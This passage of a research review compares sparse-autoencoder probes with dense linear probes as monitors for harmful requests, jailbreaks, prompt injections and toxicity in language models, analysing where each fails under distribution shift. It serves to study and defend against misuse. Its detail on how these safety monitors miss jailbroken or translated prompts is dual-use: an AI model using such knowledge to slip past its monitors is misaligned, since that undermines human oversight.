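A dense probe has better options than using the last token or the maximum of each entry. It can score every token separately and take the highest score (4 in the example), or learn which tokens to attend to. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that both of their pooling rules lose information and suggested that attention-based pooling might help both classifiers, but did not test it. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that max-pooled latents did not consistently beat dense probes with attention-based pooling.

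Part of the 0.06 advantage on translated prompts may come from pooling rather than from the latents generalizing better, though it's hard to say how much. A pooling advantage should also appear on the English prompts, where the gap was smaller, so pooling alone would explain the result only if it matters more for translated and encoded text. That is possible, because a last-token probe depends on the model having summarised the prompt by the end, and the model may do this less well for base64 than for English. Comparing against a well-pooled dense probe on the same prompts would have shown how much pooling contributed.

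Anthropic's team also trained decision trees. Trees trained on latents beat trees trained on raw activations, though both did worse than logistic regression. This comparison is weak evidence about dense probes, which combine all the raw entries instead of checking them one at a time, as trees do.

### DeepMind's harmful-intent probes

Smith and colleagues looked for harmful intent in general. They labeled a harmful prompt as harmful even when a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing it, so the probes had to detect what the user wanted rather than whether the model would refuse.

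The team took harmful requests for training from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The shifted test used harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal set of chat prompts. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, using four types in training and two others in the shifted test. Where they had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in training to make the test harder.

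They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text. In training, some prompts asked the model to count the words in a harmful request, or listed the request among other instructions and told the model to ignore it. The shifted test used two other rewordings, asking the model to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. A probe that reacted only to dangerous words would fail on these prompts.

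The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples in total. They read activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Unlike Anthropic's team, they found that max-pooling was only slightly better than reading activations only at the marker that ends the user's turn. They think the model collects information about harmfulness at that marker, which would leave little for pooling to add.

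The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. A k-sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples from the same distribution. Probes with five or more latents came close to the dense probe overall, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The results were similar whether the team chose latents by the difference in average activity or by a penalised regression.

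The Google DeepMind team at first suspected that its SAEs caused the gap to the dense probe. It had trained the original SAEs for its chat model on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own conversations. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both methods helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap. The best fine-tuned latent came close to the dense probe in some cases.

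Anthropic's gain from extra biology text suggests another remedy, training the SAE on text like the prompts it will classify. Smith and colleagues tried a version of this by adding the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data, but it made no significant difference. They also reinitialised some latents so that the SAE could learn new ones from chat data, again without a clear effect. They warned, though, that their set-up may have been too noisy to detect such differences.

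### The ceiling problem

An AUROC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for a better detector. If half of the 3,850 shifted prompts were harmful, the dense probe would get this score by ranking two of those 1,925 harmful prompts below every harmless one and ranking the rest correctly (1 − 2/1,925 ≈ 0.999). A perfect SAE probe would correct only those two errors. The experiment could therefore show that SAE probes were worse than the dense probe or about equal to it, but it could hardly show that they were better.

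The negative result is still some evidence against the claim. The SAE probes handled this shift less well than the dense probe did, which shouldn't have happened if a sparse probe's bias toward simple solutions made it reliably robust. But the claim is about cases where ordinary probes fail, and this test had almost none.

Before training the probes, the team used SAE latents to find and remove spurious cues such as the question marks. They said this slightly disadvantaged SAEs, because a dense probe might otherwise have learned the same cues and generalized less well. However, a sparse probe might have learned them too. Removing the cues helped both detectors, but it also made the test a weaker measure of which one better resists spurious correlations.

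Dense probes don't always do this well on new datasets. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports much worse transfer for probes trained with one set of malicious prompts and tested on others. One probe, on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, classified 99.4% of prompts correctly on familiar data. On new datasets, it correctly classified 89.8% of the harmless prompts, but only 1.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench.

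A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain that failure. Every HarmBench prompt scored below the threshold, while 10.2% of the harmless prompts scored above it, so the AUROC for separating the two sets can't have been higher than 0.898. DeepMind's probe may have done better because its training data included jailbroken requests and harmless prompts made from harmful text, so it couldn't rely on many of the easier cues. A dense probe still leaves plenty of room for improvement under some distribution shifts.

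Probes can also misclassify harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that dense probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in an independent set, and that thresholds chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another. DeepMind's shifted data contained prompts of this kind, but an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't measure how many of them the probe would have flagged at a threshold chosen on the training data.

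The ceiling problem affects other comparisons of probes. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, wanted to predict how a probe's performance depends on model size and the number of labels, but they found existing safety datasets either too small or already saturated, so they built six harder ones. Differences between methods can also depend heavily on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests dense probes that read the model's activations after an added instruction to classify the prompt. The instruction improved detection on shifted data by up to about four AUROC points, and the gains were largest where the original probe was weakest (a correlation of −0.78 between gain and original performance). DeepMind's test would not have shown the same improvement, and it might not have shown an advantage from latents either.

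### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that their team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least in the short term. They called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when they used SAEs to probe models, remove knowledge from them and steer their behaviour. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks where they beat simpler methods.

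The team planned to study other subjects, such as the differences between related models and the workings of models trained to deceive. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not advise everyone to abandon them. Google DeepMind released a second collection of SAEs, for its Gemma 3 models, later that year.

Neel Nanda, one of the study's contributors, later wrote in an exchange with Marks that the probing result was only one reason for his change of view. He had also seen SAEs fail at other practical tasks and learned of technical flaws such as missing concepts, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. His team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. The decision is therefore weak evidence about generalization, since much of the motivation for it was unrelated to distribution shift.

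Marks disagreed about what the experiment had tested. He thought it tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, and he considered the arguments for expecting that fairly weak. He thought that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes a large advantage, so the result did not count against SAEs specifically. Nanda replied that he would have been satisfied with an SAE probe that was close behind the dense one, but that the actual gap implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

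Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes, with no change to the sparse probing method. This gives some support to Nanda's second explanation, since at least part of the original gap came from the quality of the SAE. But the sparse probe still did not match the dense probe, whose score of 0.999 left almost no room to measure an improvement over it.

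### Does the advantage on translated prompts hold up?

Other groups have tested latents and raw activations across languages, which was the shift that favoured latents in Anthropic's study. Their results are mixed.

Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Their SAE had 512,000 latents and was trained on data that included chats but, unlike Anthropic's, no extra text about the harms in question. In distribution, an SAE probe with max-pooling and 1,000 selected latents outperformed a last-token probe on raw activations. They then trained on English passages and tested on other languages. They also tested generalization between single messages and longer conversations.

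The SAE probes generalized poorly across languages compared with the last-token probes, but the methods performed more similarly across conversation formats. The SAE probes sometimes did worse in two of the four combinations of shift and harm type. This is in the opposite direction from Anthropic's result on translated prompts, even though the dense probe's pooling was no better than in that study.

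However, Tillman and Mossing compared the out-of-distribution performance of probes that did equally well on familiar data. An SAE probe that needs fewer labels to reach a given score on English can look worse in this comparison even if it matches or beats the dense probe when both are trained on the same labels. The test sets were also small. The whole test set had 149 positive examples of harassment, only some of which were in languages other than English.

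Latents do better in toxicity detection. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained on raw activations, using Gemma 2 9B and toxic text in several languages. In most settings, classifiers on latents from the middle and later layers matched those on raw activations and often beat them, and using only 10 to 50 latents reduced performance only slightly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAEs for the Qwen models, offers a possible reason why the results vary. Some toxicity latents respond in several languages, particularly in the middle layers, but the overlap is uneven and depends on how distant the languages are. A classifier trained on English would keep its advantage only if the latents it selected also worked in the new language.

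### Tests on entire datasets left out of training

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, and its test was hard enough to keep scores from bunching near the maximum. Max Fomin, who works at the company Zenity, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged one very small dataset into a much larger related one, leaving 17. The harmful prompts included direct requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (which hide instructions in material such as emails), and attempts to extract a secret password. He tested each detector on each dataset in turn, after training it on the other 16.

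A dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when they came from different ones. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.838 on the unseen datasets. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the SAE probe had higher accuracy than the dense probe.

| Model | Accuracy, dense probe | Accuracy, SAE probe | AUROC, dense probe | AUROC, SAE probe |
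|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% | 0.920 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% | 0.910 | not reported |

In the main comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, the last layer with an available SAE. This difference in layers does not explain the result, because a dense probe on layer 27 reached 82.3% accuracy, slightly higher than the dense probe on layer 31.

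Most of the difference in accuracy comes from one dataset, BIPIA, which contains 15,000 prompts, nearly all with malicious instructions embedded in emails, code or tables. The dense probe classified 63.1% of them correctly and the SAE probe 26.1%. Without BIPIA, the dense probe's overall lead shrinks from about 7 percentage points to 2.4, and the SAE probe was ahead on 9 of the 17 datasets. Accuracy on BIPIA is also erratic, since a dense probe on layer 25 classified only 14.2% of the prompts correctly.

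On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probe and the dense probe each led on two of the four datasets closest to the harmful requests in the earlier studies. The SAE probe was about two points ahead on AdvBench and on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. The dense probe was ahead by 6.6 points on HarmBench and by 13.9 on a set of multilingual jailbreaks. Both probes missed more than half of HarmBench, which they had not seen in training, so there was plenty of room for latents to do better on harmful requests, but they showed no consistent advantage.

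Fomin's SAE probe could put weight on all 131,072 latents, with the usual penalty on squared weights, so it was not sparse in the sense of the original argument. The experiment therefore tests whether the latents are a better input, but not whether choosing a few of them protects against spurious cues. Extra flexibility may itself have hurt performance, since a small neural network on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the SAE probe's.

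The Gemma result is the clearest exception in favour of latents, but accuracy at a fixed threshold depends on both how well a probe ranks prompts and how well the threshold suits its scores. The dense probe on Gemma ranked prompts slightly better than the one on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.920 against 0.912, yet its accuracy was 13.5 points lower, so its threshold of 0.5 was probably wrong for the new datasets. The SAE probe may have ranked the prompts better, or the threshold from training may simply have remained a better fit for its scores. Either would help an operator who has no labelled examples from the new distribution to reset the threshold with, but only better ranking would show that the latents had captured more of what makes a prompt harmful.

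## Comparisons across many classification datasets

A test on harmful requests covers a single concept, so the result may depend on whether the SAE has good latents for it. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing SAE probes with dense probes on 113 classification tasks. They presented the study at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, and other researchers now use the tasks as a benchmark. But only eight of the tasks have a shifted test set, so most of the study measures performance on data similar to the training data.

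### The 113 tasks and the selection rule

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. Some are easy for a language model, such as whether a text contains the phrase "blood pressure" or whether code is in Python. The team expected others to be hard, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. The probes use Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each prompt, taken from layer 20, where dense probes did best on average. The team repeated its main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, but not the tests on shifted data.

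If researchers train many SAE probes and report the one that scores highest on the test data, part of its lead will be luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". They first trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They picked the one with the highest AUROC on held-out validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUROC measures how much SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods.

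Suppose logistic regression has the highest validation score, 0.92, and scores 0.91 on the test data. An SAE probe is then added that scores 0.93 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data. The rule now selects the SAE probe, which lowers the selected probe's test score by 0.01, even if another SAE probe that wasn't selected would have scored 0.94 on the test data.

With plenty of training data, the rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average gain when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

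The rule somewhat disadvantages SAE probes, because every extra candidate is another chance for a lucky validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that SAE probes also lost in direct comparisons without the rule. They also used test scores to decide which SAEs and values of k to try, which slightly favors the SAE probes.

Using one layer for every task may be a bigger problem. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the lead authors' post about the study, pointed out that a model may represent a concept in a few directions at one layer and only as scattered traces at layer 20. A dense probe can add up the traces, but a k-sparse probe can't. The commenter suggested letting the rule choose among several layers. Someone who replied agreed that the fixed layer favours dense probes in principle but doubted that it made much difference.

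The commenter also thought that even an ideal SAE could lose on some of these tasks, because a model of this size may have no direction at any layer for a concept like "the second sentence follows from the first". On this view, the study is better evidence about SAE probes as a practical tool than about whether SAEs find the model's concepts.

### Eight distribution shifts

For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples from a different distribution.

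| Training task | Change in the test data |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room", "social security" or "control group"? (three tasks) | Another language |
| Was this historical figure male, American or a politician? (three tasks) | Altered forms of the names, or cartoon characters instead of historical figures |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | Harder items from an existing collection |
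| Does one text logically support another? | Harder items from the same collection |

The quiver rule doesn't work here because the validation data come from the training distribution, so they can't be used to predict which probe will do best after the shift. The team therefore compared one SAE probe with one logistic regression on each task, and the logistic regressions did better overall. The SAE probes did poorly on the "living room", politician and logical support tasks, which each involve a different kind of shift, so their weakness was not limited to translation. In the translation task, the latent that best recognised "living room" did not respond to the French phrase at all.

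Eight shifts are too few for a general conclusion. Even if the shifts were independent, two equally good methods would split the wins 6–2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time. They aren't independent, since three use translation and three use the same set of historical figures. The test sets are also small. If half of the 300 examples are positive, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of roughly ±0.05, though the margin for the difference between two probes can be narrower because both are tested on the same examples.

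The SAE may also have been a poor choice. The team picked it because descriptions of its latents were available. It had 114 active latents on average, but most other experiments used the SAEs with the most active latents, which the team had found gave better probes. A fairer test might have narrowed the gap. Also, none of the eight tasks involved harmful intent or deception. The results are evidence against the claim that SAE probes reliably generalize better than dense probes, but they don't show that SAE probes generally do worse.

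### How pooling changed the win rate

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to explain why Anthropic's team had found an advantage for latents. The team had used a single dataset, which may have happened to favour latents. The advantage may also have come from pooling, since Anthropic's classifiers on latents had used every token in the prompt.

When both SAE probes and dense probes read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the tasks. They won on 19.6% when they used each latent's maximum over all tokens and the dense probes still read only the last token. This increase may not reflect an advantage of latents, because only the SAE probes used the whole prompt.

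The last step was to give the dense probe a good way to use every token too. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, xₜ · v is that token's score, and aₜ is the score's weight. In this method, called attention pooling, the weights add up to 1, so a token with a high value of xₜ · q counts for more and the others count for less.

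It solves the problem in the two-token example from the previous section, where the tokens scored 4 and −6 along the concept's direction, (1, −1). If q and v both equal that direction, the first token gets a weight of 0.99995, so the pooled score is almost exactly 4.

The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7% when each detector used either attention pooling or the last token, whichever did better on validation data.

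These percentages come from a small number of tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues mention 60 randomly chosen tasks, but their table of scores lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The scores themselves tell more than the win rates do. Here are four of the harder tasks, with the averages over all 46:

| Task | Dense probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum over tokens | Dense probe, attention pooling |
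|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Sadness in tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Medical texts on digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

On the first three, the pooled SAE probe beats the last-token dense probe by 0.025 to 0.066 but loses to the dense probe with attention pooling. Digestive disease is the only task where the SAE probe beats both dense probes by more than 0.01. The ceiling problem also returns, because the last-token dense probe has an AUROC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 tasks.

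The pooling experiment shows that an unequal baseline can create an apparent advantage for latents, but all of its test data came from the training distribution. The team did not repeat the eight shifted tests with pooled probes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Anthropic's result on translated prompts came from pooling.

### How the team's conclusions changed

A few months before the paper, the same team published a more optimistic post based on about 60 datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools, especially with few training examples or corrupted labels. The paper does not repeat that conclusion.

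Part of the change came from how the team selected probes. Some early wins on noisy data depended on taking the highest test score among several probes. Kantamneni and Engels explain that when the team chose by validation score instead, it could no longer tell reliably when an SAE probe would be the better choice. If three equally good probes have test scores that vary independently by about 0.025 around the true value, the highest score will overstate that probe's performance by about 0.02 on average.

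Stronger baselines removed much of the remaining apparent advantage of SAEs. Adding attention pooling to the baseline eliminated most of the gain SAE probes had shown from reading every token. A dense probe also revealed some of the same dataset flaws that SAE latents had seemed uniquely able to reveal. Kantamneni and Engels write that they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they improved the baseline.

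The post had not claimed an advantage on shifted data. Most of the differences it reported on the eight shifted tasks were within the margin of error. The clear exceptions were the translations, where dense probes did much better, which the post attributed to the SAEs being trained mostly on English text.

### One concept in five kinds of data

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, took the opposite approach and followed one concept across very different datasets. The concept was answerability, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, which pairs a passage with a question that the passage may or may not answer, and tested them on four other kinds of data:

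- short passages with similar questions, from a dataset called IDK
- yes-or-no questions about a passage, from BoolQ
- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a person mentioned in an article, where the name belongs to a famous actor or is invented

The last of these needs knowledge that isn't in the text, so it's a much bigger change than a new language.

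Heindrich and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. On new SQuAD examples, the dense probe had an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best single latents about 0.8. On the other datasets, latents ranged from almost random to better than the dense probe. At layer 31, several latents and the dense probe did well on the equations. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on IDK. Some also did well on the questions about actors, where the dense probe did badly, but the latents failed on BoolQ.

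The actor questions look like the exception that the original argument predicts, but the latents that did well there were picked as the best of a group using results on the new data. An operator would have to pick a latent before seeing such data, and accuracy on SQuAD did not reliably predict which latents would do well on it. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

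When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with an accuracy above 0.8 for every one. But at layer 20, a search on SQuAD did not select the latents that worked well for BoolQ, the equations or the actors. The selection procedure was therefore a large part of the problem for answerability, and a better one might find latents that transfer.

The dense probe was no more dependable. Heindrich and colleagues retrained it on ten random samples of SQuAD, and its accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly between samples, even though the ten probes had similar directions. A comparison based on one training sample could easily be reversed by using a different sample. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made results considerably worse in many cases, for both latents and dense probes.

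The main results also use each latent's value before the activation function sets low values to zero. That value is a linear score, like a dense probe's, so any advantage on the actor questions comes from the direction the SAE learned without labels, not from the code's sparsity. Using the values after the activation function left fewer useful latents but did not change the overall findings.

### Toxicity across languages

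The most favourable results for latents come from Jack Gallifant, Shan Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used the same family of SAEs as Kantamneni and colleagues but used the latents differently. They summed each latent's activity over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the latents instead of a selected few.

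In the toxicity tests with different amounts of training data, the classifiers on latents had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, and the dense probes had scores of 0.80 to 0.85. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches. The tests covered training in the target language and training in English.

Latent-based classifiers trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Translating the test texts into English first did no better than training on the original language.

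Latents' lead also depends on how one summarises the results. The classifiers on all latents had the highest peak scores, but their results varied more than those of the dense probes, partly because they transferred poorly from German to Chinese. Gallifant and colleagues also tested classifiers on the 10 to 50 latents that differed most between toxic and harmless texts. These had lower peak scores than the classifiers on all latents, but their average F1 was higher and their results varied less. An operator who can't test every new language would probably prefer the more stable detector.

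*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) suggests why generalizing from German to Chinese might be especially hard. In its controlled tests on SAEs for Gemma models, changing the script affected the latents more than changing the wording, language or meaning. German shares a script with English but not with Chinese.

Kantamneni and colleagues object that the dense probes in the toxicity study read only the last token, while the classifiers on latents used the whole text. Their own pooling experiment shows how much this can matter. They also converted latents to ones and zeros, using the same threshold of 1 as Gallifant and colleagues, and this made their SAE probes worse. This wasn't an exact replication, because they took the maximum over tokens instead of the sum. Gallifant and colleagues accept that the two studies conflict and leave the explanation to future work. Without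 a dense probe that uses every token, their results can't show that toxicity classifiers transfer across languages better when trained on latents than on raw activations.

### Newer SAEs and other kinds of data

Work from 2026 gives little sign that newer SAE designs have closed the gap, although the 2025 results might reflect immature SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma 2 2B and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces another design, which clearly beats older SAEs on SAEBench, a separate benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the same tasks to compare a sparse-coding method with six kinds of SAE, with probes limited to one or five units. A dictionary that does better in comparisons like these may still do worse than a dense probe.

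*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations, where researchers know exactly which features are present. The best SAE design identified these features with an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974. Noisy labels or badly defined concepts can't explain this gap, because the data have neither. However, the logistic regressions had the large advantage of correct labels for two million activations.

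*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares dense probes with single latents for recognising common shapes in protein chains, using Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The dense probe had an F1 of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best single latent had 0.73 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the dense probe's F1 in the main part of the model, so the latents held most of the information, but it was spread over many of them.

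None of these 2026 comparisons tests the probes on shifted data. They show that SAE probes still tend to perform worse than dense probes on in-distribution data, so SAE probes would have to lose much less performance under a shift to outperform dense probes there.

### Differences between the studies

Four studies have tested probes across languages, with opposite results, so they offer the best chance to see which differences in method matter.

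| Study | Task | Latents used | Tokens used for latents | Tokens used for dense probe | Better in new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons prompts | Those left by a sparsity penalty | Maximum over all | Last token or maximum | Latents |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Toxic text | All, as ones and zeros | Sum over all | Last token | Latents at their best |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Presence of a phrase | A selected subset | Last token | Last token | Dense probe |
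| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence and other restricted content | 1,000 | Maximum over all | Last token | Dense probe |

Pooling alone doesn't explain the pattern. Both studies that favoured latents used latents from every token, but so did Tillman and Mossing, who found the opposite. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against attributing the conflicting results of Gallifant's and Kantamneni's teams to pooling, since the teams also used different latents, classifiers and baselines.

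Anthropic's result may be due to its SAE's training text, which included a great deal of extra biology. Training text can't explain why Gallifant's and Kantamneni's teams disagreed, since both used Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2. They may have disagreed because their tasks differed. To recognise "living room" in French, a probe needs a latent that responds to that phrase in both English and French. Toxic text has many signs, and a classifier that can use every latent may find some that work across languages. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by running both tasks with the same kind of probe.

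Another objection to the negative results, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is that most of the evaluations used clean labels and very little distribution shift. Goodfire reports that SAE probes did better than other methods when trained on synthetic data and tested on real data from a deployed service. The objection fits most of the 113 tasks, but it fits the harmful-intent test by Smith and colleagues less well because they changed both the datasets and the jailbreaks.

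The survey proposes a study that would hold the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort fixed while varying the pooling, the selection of latents, how closely the representation is fitted to the task, and the classifier's capacity. To test generalization, the study would also need many independent distribution shifts on which a well-pooled dense probe makes a substantial number of mistakes.

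## Experiments that trace why features fail to transfer

An SAE probe can fail on shifted data because it relies on irrelevant latents, or because the relevant latents stop activating. Irrelevant latents are easy to remove from a probe, but relevant latents that don't activate can only be fixed by changing the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for both problems in three of the shifted tasks where their SAE probes had performed badly.

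### The "living room" latent

In the "living room" task, a single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On the French test set, its AUROC was 0.64.

The team had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activity on each version. It was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and inactive on the French one. The latent seems to represent an English expression more than a kind of room, which its description did not indicate.

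If the latent were inactive on every French prompt, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, since all the prompts would tie. Its AUROC would be 0.64 if it responded to 28% of the positive prompts and none of the negative ones. So the latent probably picked up something from the surrounding text in a minority of cases.

Dense probes did much better on the translated tasks, so the activations contained information about the phrase that carried over from English to French. This latent did not capture that information.

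### Removing spurious latents

To test whether irrelevant latents caused the failure, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight latents that best separated the classes in each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance. The team then trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If irrelevant latents were causing the failure, probes without them should do better on shifted data.

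These are the eight latents for "living room", in o1's order of relevance:

| What the latent responds to, according to its description | AUROC, English validation data | AUROC, French test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house, such as the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
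| Places and attractions, often in travel writing | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and samples | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Pruning should remove latents like the one for technical terms, which separated the English prompts well but did worse than guessing on the French ones. However, o1 ranked the latent for laboratory equipment last, and that latent had the highest AUROC in French. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the latent's description may be poor, or that the French test set has a spurious pattern of its own. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French scores is 0.17 across all eight latents and 0.75 without the laboratory latent.

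Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the logical support task. The paper's text says that the AUROC on the politician task also "increases", by 0.077. This looks like a mistake, because the paper concludes in the next sentence that the task needs all eight latents, and it says in both the figure's caption and the appendix that pruning did not help there. If the AUROC fell by 0.077, the three changes average almost zero.

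Even where pruning helped, the gains were small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64 on "living room", so the team concluded that spurious latents were not the main cause. The test also favored pruning, because the team told o1 what the distribution shift would be and asked it to mark down latents that would be spurious under it. An operator usually doesn't know the shift in advance.

Pruning can only choose from the latents a probe already has, and none of these eight scored above 0.65 in French. A better one may exist elsewhere in the dictionary of about 131,000 latents. Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked on each of their answerability datasets, but they often could not identify them from the training data.

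### The reconstruction gap

Smith and colleagues used a different test to find out whether the SAE itself was losing useful information. They trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. Since the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents' directions, the probe's score before it is converted to a probability is

w · x̂ + b = (w · d₀ + b) + Σ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

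This probe can use every latent, weighting latent i by w · dᵢ, so selecting too few latents cannot explain poor performance. If it does worse than a dense probe on x, the likely cause is information that the SAE lost or distorted.

| SAE | AUROC lost on familiar test data | AUROC lost on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On shifted data, the dense probe misranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of prompts with the original activations and about 49 in 1,000 with reconstructions from the original SAE. A developer who checked the SAE only on familiar data would have seen a loss of about 0.002 and concluded that the SAE kept everything important.

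The loss may have been so much larger on shifted data for at least two reasons. The SAE may have discarded part of the signal that transfers while keeping cues that were good enough for the training distribution. Or it may have reconstructed unfamiliar jailbreaks less accurately, losing more information from those prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of some shifted prompts and testing it on the rest could distinguish these explanations. If that probe were almost perfect, the reconstructions would still contain the information, and the original probe must have relied on cues that don't transfer.

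Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between sparse SAE probes and the dense probe but reduced the reconstruction loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. It may therefore have helped mainly by gathering the signal for harmful intent into fewer latents, where a sparse probe could use it, and less by preserving more of it.

### DeepMind's four explanations

Smith and colleagues proposed four explanations for why sparse probes did not pick out the true signal:

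- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not produce a good sparse probe.
- The model may have suitable concepts that the SAE's latents represent imprecisely.
- The dictionary may have no latents for some of the important concepts, so the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as the true signal, which leaves a sparse probe no reason to prefer the signal.

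The team suspected a mixture of causes. Better SAEs could fix imprecise or missing latents, but they would not help if harmful intent is not a simple concept. The team thought that if good SAEs fail to isolate the concepts developers care about, the method could have a fundamental problem. A less serious explanation is that harmful intent is vague and depends on the judgement of the people who label the data, but the team noted that it would then be surprising for a dense probe to generalize so well.

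The complexity of a concept can't fully explain why its latent fails to transfer. It may contribute, since the best single latent could not fit DeepMind's training data, as one would expect if harmful intent were a complicated concept. But fine-tuning made single latents much better at detecting harmful intent without changing the concept or the labels, and the latent for "living room", a very simple concept, also failed to transfer.

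The evidence that spurious latents are the main cause of failed transfer is weak. Pruning them helped little in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Smith and colleagues removed the spurious cues they found in their data before training, but the gap between sparse and dense probes remained.

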